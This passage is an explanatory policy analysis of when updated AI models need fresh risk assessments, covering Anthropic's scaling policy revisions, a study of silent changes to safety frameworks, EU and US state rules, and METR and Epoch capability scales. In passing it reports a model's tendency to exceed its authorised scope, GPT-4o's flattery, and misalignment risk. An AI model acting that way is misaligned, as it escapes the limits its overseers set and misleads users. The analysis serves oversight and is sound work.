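| 1.0, September 2023 | Each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | The latest model |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements after pre-training | The model that reached either limit |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Three to six months since the last report | All public models and some internal ones |

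*Effective compute* combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective compute has risen by a factor of K if a new model performs as well as the baseline model would have with K times as much training compute.

Suppose that, across a company's past models, every fourfold increase in training compute added six points on a coding test. The baseline model scores 60, and a new model trained with twice as much compute scores 66. The new model's effective compute is four times the baseline's, because better methods doubled the effect of the extra compute. It therefore needs a new assessment, which a rule based on training compute alone would not have required.

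Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, using data related to dangerous capabilities, but called the choice of method an open research question. It had no similar measure for later improvements like fine-tuning, better prompts and agent software, so its policy used the number of months elapsed as a proxy.

The rule compared each model with the last comprehensively assessed model, not with its immediate predecessor. This matters when a developer updates often. If each update raises effective compute by a factor of 1.4, no single update comes near a fourfold increase, but the fifth brings the total increase to a factor of 5.4. If a model was below both limits, the policy required no further testing, so the earlier assessment continued to apply. The staff member responsible for the policy could still order a new assessment.

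Anthropic did not keep the three-month interval. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy page that it completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance.

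The first policy had another safeguard for carrying over results, a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold. A model that passed with this buffer should still have been below the threshold when the next fourfold rise prompted a new test. But in one domain Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and in 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could predict such margins with confidence.

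By 2026, Anthropic had also lost confidence in the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that because its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests couldn't show the risk was high either. It had supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Frequent assessments are of limited use if the assessors can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

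The new policy relies more on argument and less on fixed limits. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility is the policy's fundamental design principle and that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

### How Anthropic disclosed the change

Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger in version 3.0, but a reader could easily have missed this. The changelog entry for that version describes a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement for details. The announcement explains the new three-to-six-month reports but doesn't mention effective compute. The old trigger appears only in the changelog's 2024 entry. Anthropic's policy page has redlines, which mark every textual change, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0.

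Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often developers leave such changes out of their own accounts. The study collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, together with their changelogs, redlines and announcements. It traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, in four steps:

1. Divide the older version into commitments, meaning statements that the developer will or may follow some practice.
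2. Find each commitment in the newer version and record whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Record new commitments too.
3. Count a change as material if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. (A change can meet this test without being large enough to alter a reader's view of the risk.)
4. Ask whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance, the change is partially announced. Otherwise it is silent.

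Zhu's strict rate of silent revision is the share of material changes that developers announced only partially or not at all, while the lenient rate counts only those not announced at all. Overall, the strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval, 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate was 30%. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

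One of Anthropic's own Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 others. Repeated runs of the model agreed well with one another, but nobody besides Zhu coded the commitments by hand. The review changed four judgements about what had happened to a commitment and 56 about how the developer had announced it. Most of the 56 reclassified a change from silent to partially announced, which lowers the lenient rate but doesn't affect the strict rate, so the strict rate is safer to cite.

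The same test suggests that Anthropic changed the fourfold trigger silently, or at best announced only part of the change. Readers of Anthropic's account would learn about the new schedule but not that a jump in effective compute no longer required an assessment. It is harder to say whether the policy became weaker, because Anthropic gave up a numerical trigger but promised regular reports on many more models. Zhu's rule is to code a commitment as weakened, and flag it as mixed, when it becomes weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

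Redlines help a great deal. When Anthropic issued version 3.1, it explained two changes and described both as minor. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, all visible in the redline. Without it, two of the five would have counted as silent on the strict measure. But a redline doesn't show which of the marked changes matter.

### What a Risk Report has to cover

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires each report to have a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must include every model publicly available on that date. It must also include any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either by accelerating AI research or through misalignment (pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale,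 fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

For each of these models, the company must present its evaluation results and safeguards. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A Risk Report therefore still depends on tests of individual versions, but it can apply one version's results to another, much as a system card does. The company must also describe where its safeguards departed from those in the previous report and review its decisions since then to deploy powerful models internally.

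Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February and its second on August 14. The second had a coverage date of July 15, so it used the full 30 days allowed between coverage and publication. The most capable model in the August report, which Anthropic called Model 2, was not available to the public, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release.

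In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. A model that is never sold normally gets no system card, so a reader who relied on system cards might never have learned that Anthropic had a model this capable.

In the report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, partly because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

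A third change concerned chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic revised one of the February report's verdicts for the worse. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help building these weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. The February report came out during this gap, which affected 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

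That verdict could become wrong without any change to a model's weights, because the fault was in the deployed configuration. The fault also lasted eleven months, so no single system card was the obvious place to report it. In a periodic report, Anthropic had to compare its safeguards with its earlier description of them.

### Overall risk and the risk of one release

The main argument for reporting by period is that risk comes from everything a company runs at once. Suppose a company runs eight models, each with an independent 0.2% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The total risk is about 1.6% per year, but a reviewer who assesses each release separately would find an added risk of only 0.2% each time, and could approve all eight as low-risk without considering the total.

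Real models also share safeguards, staff and servers, so their risks are not independent. A faulty classifier can expose several models at once. A new model that carries some risk may still lower the company's overall risk if it replaces an older model with weaker protections.

Anthropic's policy uses "marginal risk" differently, to refer to an argument that the company's models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems already create. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution may be small. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the Risk Report, but if the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it.

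A fixed schedule, like that of company accounts, also lets assessors spend weeks on evidence that concerns the whole company without delaying a launch. However, because the report doesn't delay releases, it can't stop a bad one. Under version 2.2, a comprehensive assessment led directly to a decision about deployment, whereas a Risk Report may review such a decision months later.

### Models released between reports

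Reporting by period can leave new models uncovered for months because models aren't released on a schedule. If reports are six months apart and each has a 30-day lag, a model released the day after one coverage date may not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. The August report did not cover Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 because they came out after July 15. Even the lag before publication may be too long. Mowshowitz writes that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now "seems like quite a while".

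Anthropic's answer is that system cards continue alongside the Risk Reports. The policy also requires a separate analysis in two situations:

- The company publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than all those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

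In version 3.0, public releases were compared with the models in the most recent Risk Report. Version 3.4 also includes models that Anthropic has analysed elsewhere, such as in a system card, so Anthropic doesn't have to repeat the analysis for a second model that is no more capable than the first. But readers now have to consult several documents to work out which models form the baseline.

Between the two Risk Reports, Anthropic published such an analysis of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7. Three days later, the company corrected the document to clarify that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

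The two kinds of document also affect each other. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to the August report, which explained that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made Anthropic less certain about its models' behaviour. This may partly explain why Opus 5.5 received a higher risk rating than Opus 5, since Anthropic reassessed the evidence about its models in general between the two releases.

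Anthropic's continued publication of system cards addresses much of the objection, but the company still decides what counts as "significantly" more capable. The earlier policy set a numerical threshold, although Anthropic had not settled how to measure it. The current policy also doesn't require an extra analysis when a safeguard fails. Neither of its two conditions would have required Anthropic to report on the classifier gap, which ended in April, before the next Risk Report.

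### Updating when the evidence changes

A third possibility is to revise a risk assessment whenever important new evidence arrives. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how developers and regulators might estimate AI risks more rigorously. They call for institutions that can maintain and update risk models over time. (A risk model in this sense is a structured estimate of how harm could occur and how likely it is.)

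One approach they compare uses Bayesian networks, which represent a chain of events as linked probabilities. In a cyberattack, for instance, the chance of stealing data depends on whether the attacker first gets into the network. Assessors can revise these probabilities with new evidence from benchmarks, red-teaming or real incidents, and the rest of the estimate changes accordingly.

Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model is prone to attacking systems outside its permitted scope. Then an incident occurs that is five times as likely with this tendency as without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. The assessors have a reason to update their report that day, even if the next one isn't due for five months and the developer has released nothing new.

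The numbers are difficult to obtain. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities and that large networks are hard to compute. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace assume that engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, but engineers cannot do this for general-purpose AI. There is no agreement yet on the best methods.

A simpler version would not need a full risk model. A developer could list in advance the assumptions behind its latest ratings, such as "the classifiers run on all traffic", and commit to publishing an update within a set time if any of them turns out to be false. Anthropic's fourfold rule was also triggered by evidence, but only by evidence of gains in capability, so it would not have required a new assessment when the classifiers failed to run.

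## The EU and US state laws on when a model counts as new or changed

Under the EU's Code of Practice for the most capable AI models, a developer states in advance which foreseeable conditions would overturn its reasons for considering a model safe, and it has to update its safety report if one of them occurs. California, New York and Illinois instead require a report when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. Under both approaches, the hard part is deciding which updates are large enough to trigger these requirements.

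### One pre-training run, one model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform. This definition doesn't settle whether an update creates a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) read "model" broadly, because developers may distil a model (train another model on its outputs), quantise it (store its weights at lower precision) or merge the weights of several models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and whatever the same company later develops from that run is still the same model, before or after launch.

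This is a model family in the pre-training sense, regardless of product names. If the three 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o came from one pre-training run, they are one model under this rule. A developer could raise the version number without creating a new model, or start a new pre-training run and have two models with the same name.

The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU. As the Commission uses the word "model", a model can therefore be placed on the market only once, and later versions are changes to it. The Code of Practice requires a full risk assessment before the first launch. The Code's rules about changes determine whether a version released a year later also gets one.

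Some duties continue for as long as the model exists. The developer has to keep its technical documentation up to date and, if the model poses "systemic risk", continuously assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The Commission tells developers below that threshold to keep monitoring the total after launch. If a model had used 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations at launch, updates that used another 5 × 10²³ would take it over the threshold, and the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

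A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify the Commission again after a "substantial change" in any of the facts behind that decision.

The Commission's definition works least well for models with mixed ancestry. If a developer merges weights from two pre-training runs, the definition leaves unclear which model the result belongs to. Distillation raises a similar question when a small model has had its own pre-training but gained much of its capability from a larger one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

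### Two meanings of "model" in the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how developers of systemic-risk models can show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories commit to giving the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on each model before launch.

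The Code's glossary uses "model" in two senses. When a developer assesses risk, it means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. When the developer compares one model with another, it means a single version.

The Code also uses "version" broadly. The term covers models fine-tuned for different purposes, and it covers models with different tools or safeguards even if their weights are identical, so many of the Code's versions are deployed configurations.

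There is a good reason for each sense. A developer that assessed only its best-protected product would miss the risk from an unprotected version that its own staff use. But a comparison needs a definite score on each side, and a family of versions doesn't have one.

In the Model Report, the developer describes every version on the market or in use and explains how their risks and safeguards differ. It also compares evaluation scores across versions, so the AI Office can see differences that a single score for the model family would not show. The developer must also describe how versions planned for the next six months may differ from current ones. The public sees much less, because developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

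### When a developer must update its Model Report

The Model Report explains why the developer considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an update if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has occurred.
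2. The model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially or will do so. The Code mentions further post-training, additional tools and more computing power per answer as possible causes.
3. People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into materially different systems.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
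5. New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because test methods have improved.

A developer might therefore have to revise its report even if its own model hasn't changed, either after a near miss with a competitor's similar model or because someone has invented a better test.

If the developer learns of a problem, it should update the report within a "reasonable" time. If it deliberately changes the model, it must complete both the update and a full risk assessment before it makes the change available. In the assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

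The developer can carry over any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. For new evaluations, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The glossary doesn't define "material", so a developer that ships updates every few weeks has both the room and a strong incentive to decide that each one is immaterial.

There are two checks on this incentive. Developers must run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance, such as dates or amounts of training compute, and the results can lead to a full assessment. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

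- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

The first exception doesn't include the word "materially". On a literal reading, even small changes rule it out, so a developer can't avoid the six-month update by splitting a large change into many small ones. This is similar to Anthropic's old rule of comparing each model with the last one it had fully assessed. The second exception is less clear for developers that keep building on one pre-training run. Their next release may be more capable, but under the Commission's definition it is the same model and has already been placed on the market.

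Each update includes a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The developer normally gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days to deliver a report if it provides an interim version without delay.

These rules still depend on what the developer knows. A company in OpenAI's position before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o might honestly have believed it had no grounds to revise its report. The Code also requires monitoring after launch and suggests collecting user feedback to do this. Such monitoring would probably have revealed the flattery within days, but users would already have had the new version.

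### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the Code sets a formal test for applying one model's results to another. A developer first needs a *safe reference model*. This can be a model that has completed the full assessment, had its risks found acceptable and had its report delivered, or one that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published. The developer must know the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards well, and must have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

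A second model counts as similarly safe or safer, for one particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could occur.
2. On relevant, up-to-date and lightweight benchmarks, every score is no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
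3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If it meets the test, it can skip outside evaluation of that risk before launch and doesn't have to give outside evaluators access afterwards. If it later finds that the reference model was not safe, it has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

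This is much stricter than relying on a shared name, and stricter than STREAM, which accepts a short description in words. The developer has to run benchmarks on both models and justify the comparison in its report. But the second condition is reliable only if the benchmarks can detect differences between the models. The easier form of SecureBio's virology test, for example, did not show the gap between o1 and o3. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks to prevent this, but it lets the developer choose which ones to use.

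The third condition depends on known or foreseeable differences. It would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorised scope once OpenAI had found it, but a developer that had not looked for such a tendency could miss it. Small gains could also add up to a large one if each similarly safe model could serve as the reference for the next. The Code limits this risk by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment. It is unclear whether an assessment with some parts skipped would qualify.

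### When another company modifies the model

The rule that everything from one pre-training run is the same model applies only to the original developer and those working on its behalf. Under the European Commission's approach, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

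Suppose a model's original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is then a third of that, about 1.7 × 10²⁵, and a company that fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations stays well below it. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is instead a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same fine-tuning exceeds it. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to count as providers, with the duties that brings.

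The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data rises with the model's size. It expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present. Most companies that become providers by passing it have duties only for their modification, so they can add details of the changes and new training data to the existing documentation. But a company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to pass the threshold takes on the full systemic-risk duties, because the Commission thinks the original developer could not have foreseen such a large change in risk.

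Compute is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to changes in safety. Someone with access to the weights may be able to train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the one-third indicator. That could still increase the risk significantly, which is the Commission's underlying test. The Commission says each case needs its own assessment, so the indicator might not be decisive. Under the Code, guarding against such attacks is mainly the original developer's responsibility, since its safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

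Under the two rules, a developer that spends half as much compute on post-training as it did on pre-training still has one model, but if an outside company does the same post-training, there are two models with two providers. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, control of the weights may help determine which of them made the modification.

### Four changes to one model

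A hypothetical company finishes a pre-training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations and signs the Code. It completes a full assessment, delivers its Model Report and launches the model on January 11. Over the next five months it makes four changes. Under the Commission's guidelines, each changed version still counts as the same model. For each change, the company therefore updates its technical documentation and asks whether Measure 7.6 also requires a new assessment and an updated Model Report.

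In March, the company fine-tunes a version for coding. Further post-training is one of the Code's examples, and a model that programs better may also be better at hacking, so the company should at least run some cybersecurity tests. Suppose its January report set the limit of acceptable risk at 60 points on one such test. The original version scored 40, and the new one scores 52.

The text supports two answers. The company could say that its justification still holds, because the score is below the limit and the Code requires a safety margin partly to allow for later gains in capability. A regulator could reply that the Code lists a material change in capability as a separate ground for an update, and that a 12-point rise is material. On that reading, the company must finish a full assessment before it releases the coding version. The Code's instruction to interpret it in light of its aim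 of assessing and reducing systemic risk favours the regulator's reading.

In April, the company plans to offer a tool that lets the model operate a computer. The weights stay the same, but the Code also lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require an update. If the tool materially changes what the model can do, the company must complete the assessment and update before offering it. If a customer builds a similar tool, the company may find out only later. The reason for the update is then a change in how people use the model, and the company has a reasonable time to respond.

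The May change is a safeguard patch. The second ground's examples don't include changes to safeguards, but the general rule still applies. A patch that only strengthens protection probably doesn't undermine the justification, so no update seems due. A patch that makes a classifier less strict, perhaps because the classifier blocked too many harmless questions, could undermine the justification, in which case it would need a full assessment first.

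The rules are harder to apply to an urgent repair. Suppose the company discovers that users can easily get round the classifier. The discovery undermines the January justification, so an update is due. Arguably the discovery triggers this update, not the repair, so the company could fix the fault at once and finish the paperwork within a reasonable time, though the Code doesn't say so explicitly. Delaying the repair for weeks would make little sense, since the vulnerable version would stay in use.

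The Code would also cover a failure like Anthropic's classifier gap. A company that had listed full classifier coverage among its conditions would have to update the report once it found the gap. A separate rule requires a company to review its whole safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate. That rule does mention safeguards that have become materially less effective.

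In June, the company raises the model's reasoning budget, letting it spend four times as much computing power on each answer. This is the third cause that the Code mentions, and the effect can be large, as o3-mini's GPQA scores showed. Whether the company needs a new assessment depends on what it tested in January. The Code tells evaluators to use enough computing power and good enough tools to bring out the model's full abilities. The January results still apply if the company tested the larger budget then, but not if it tested only the budget it was about to sell.

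Even if the company judged all four changes immaterial, it would owe the AI Office an updated report by July 11, assuming that this is one of its most capable models and that no exception applies. The model's capabilities have changed, even if only slightly. If the company instead updated the report in April, the next update would be due six months later. A series of supposedly minor changes could therefore go unreported for at most about half a year.

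### California leaves the test to developers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other "material modifications". A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

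Every frontier developer's report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all this in a system card, so an addendum to the card could presumably cover a modified version.

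SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they don't have to publish a framework, so readers can't find their threshold for a new report in either the statute or a document of their own.

A test that a developer writes for itself can still have legal force. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required report or doesn't follow its own framework. The developer also has to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so it can't quietly drop the test. This requirement partly addresses the silent revisions that Zhu measured.

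The arrangement gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A company that promises a report after every change to the weights could face a penalty whenever it misses one, while a company that promises to use "holistic judgement" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise. The case for letting developers choose is that they know their own systems and that the legislature could not foresee every kind of update. For example, a fixed rule based on training compute would miss an update that gives a model a new tool.

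California had another definition available in AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data. The law requires developers to publish documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system or service whenever they make a new one, or a "substantial modification" of one, available to Californians. It defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that materially changes functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning.

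The four changes above illustrate the difference. Under AB 2013, the coding version would very likely count. The new tool and the larger reasoning budget could count too, because the definition concerns what the product does and does not distinguish the weights from the rest of the system. The safeguard patch is less certain. Under SB 53, each answer depends on the developer's framework. One company could treat the tool as a substantial modification because it adds a capability, while another could say the model is unmodified because its weights are the same.

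SB 53 doesn't adopt AB 2013's definition, and there are reasons not to read that definition into it. Describing the data behind an update takes less work than assessing its catastrophic risks, so a broad trigger makes more sense for data disclosure than for risk assessment. The definition would also leave room for dispute, since it explains "substantial" mainly in terms of "materially". But it would have established that a change in performance matters even when a developer considers the model unchanged.

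SB 53 also requires some periodic reporting. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary can cover an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The public can't see these summaries because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

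From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer. The term "substantially modified" isn't included because the law doesn't define it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally didn't require a transparency report. Legislators added that requirement when they amended the act in 2026, copying much of California's approach, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both states require a report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. New York's law likewise requires the developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a modification is large enough to require a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

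For this purpose, the main difference between New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 is that only the RAISE Act gives a state agency general power to make rules. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will implement the act and can adopt rules as needed, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office could presumably define "substantially modified" without new legislation.

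Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer's compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The engrossed bill, an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows how the audit was designed to work. It repeats California's trigger verbatim, also without defining it, and likewise requires large developers to explain their own test. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. Within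 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Such an audit could make self-written tests more meaningful. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the updates the developer shipped during the year with the transparency reports it published, and ask why some updates had none. Outsiders can't do this, because they often don't know an update has happened. But the auditor checks compliance with the developer's own rule, so a developer whose rule is too lax can pass the audit while reporting very little, although the auditor may recommend improvements. The bill doesn't require the auditor to rerun the evaluations.

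Unlike SB 53, the bill also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This would make it easier to compare reports on successive versions, if developers identified the versions precisely.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and argues that they amount to a de facto national standard. A developer could probably write one framework for all three states. But if New York's new office defined "substantially modified" strictly, the developer would have to apply that definition either in New York alone or everywhere.

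### Dates and penalties

| Law | Date | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025 | Duties for newly launched general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2026 | Full enforcement by the Commission, including fines |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models launched before August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Transparency reports and frameworks |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The act as amended |
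| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | The act takes effect |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2028 | Frameworks and annual audits |

The engrossed Illinois bill gives no separate start date for transparency reports. If they are due from January 2027, developers will have to report substantial modifications a year before the state requires them to define the term. This gap matters less for companies that already have a framework under California's law. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

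The European Commission said in its published answers to common questions that it would treat developers that had signed the Code as acting in good faith during the first year, until August 2026, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. It also said that outside modifiers would become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

The Commission's broad definition of a model may complicate the 2027 deadline. If a company launched a model in June 2025 and released a much-improved version from the same pre-training run in late 2026, the two would legally be one model. The company could then argue that the newer version also has until August 2027 to comply. Customers would see the newer version as a new product, and a regulator could reasonably object that the 2027 deadline was meant for products already on sale when the duties began.

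## Capability indices that span many versions

Deciding whether an update is material would be easier if every version of every model had a position on one scale. Several organisations publish such scales. The nonprofit METR rates versions by the length of the software tasks they can complete, and publishes the results on a regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks. Readers can use either to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. But when a publisher changes the tasks, the software or the statistics, it has to decide what to do about all the earlier results.

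### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long each task takes a skilled person, METR usually pays people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. A model version's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the version would succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

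METR (2026) sets out the calculation in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Each version attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, typically eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR assumes that the probability of success, p, falls as the task length, t, increases, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For each version, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The slope β controls how quickly the success probability p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

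Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The curve then predicts:

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

Some tasks are near-copies of others, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

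METR fits each version's curve separately, so adding a new model does not change the earlier horizons as long as the tasks and the method stay the same.

### How the Epoch index links versions that took different tests

METR can compare versions directly because it tests them on the same tasks. Few versions have scores on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, because evaluators often never tested old models on new benchmarks, and they stop testing new models on old benchmarks once scores are close to 100%.

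The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this with a model from educational testing. Each version has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A version whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The statistician estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores.

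Shared benchmarks are essential because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. If one group of versions were tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, adding ten points to every ability and difficulty in the second group would not change any predicted score. It would therefore be impossible to tell from the data how far apart the groups were in ability.

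A version that took both kinds of test closes the gap. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0:

1. An old version scores 73% on the old benchmark, so its ability is 1.
2. A middle version scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its ability is 2.
3. The middle version scores 50% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 2.
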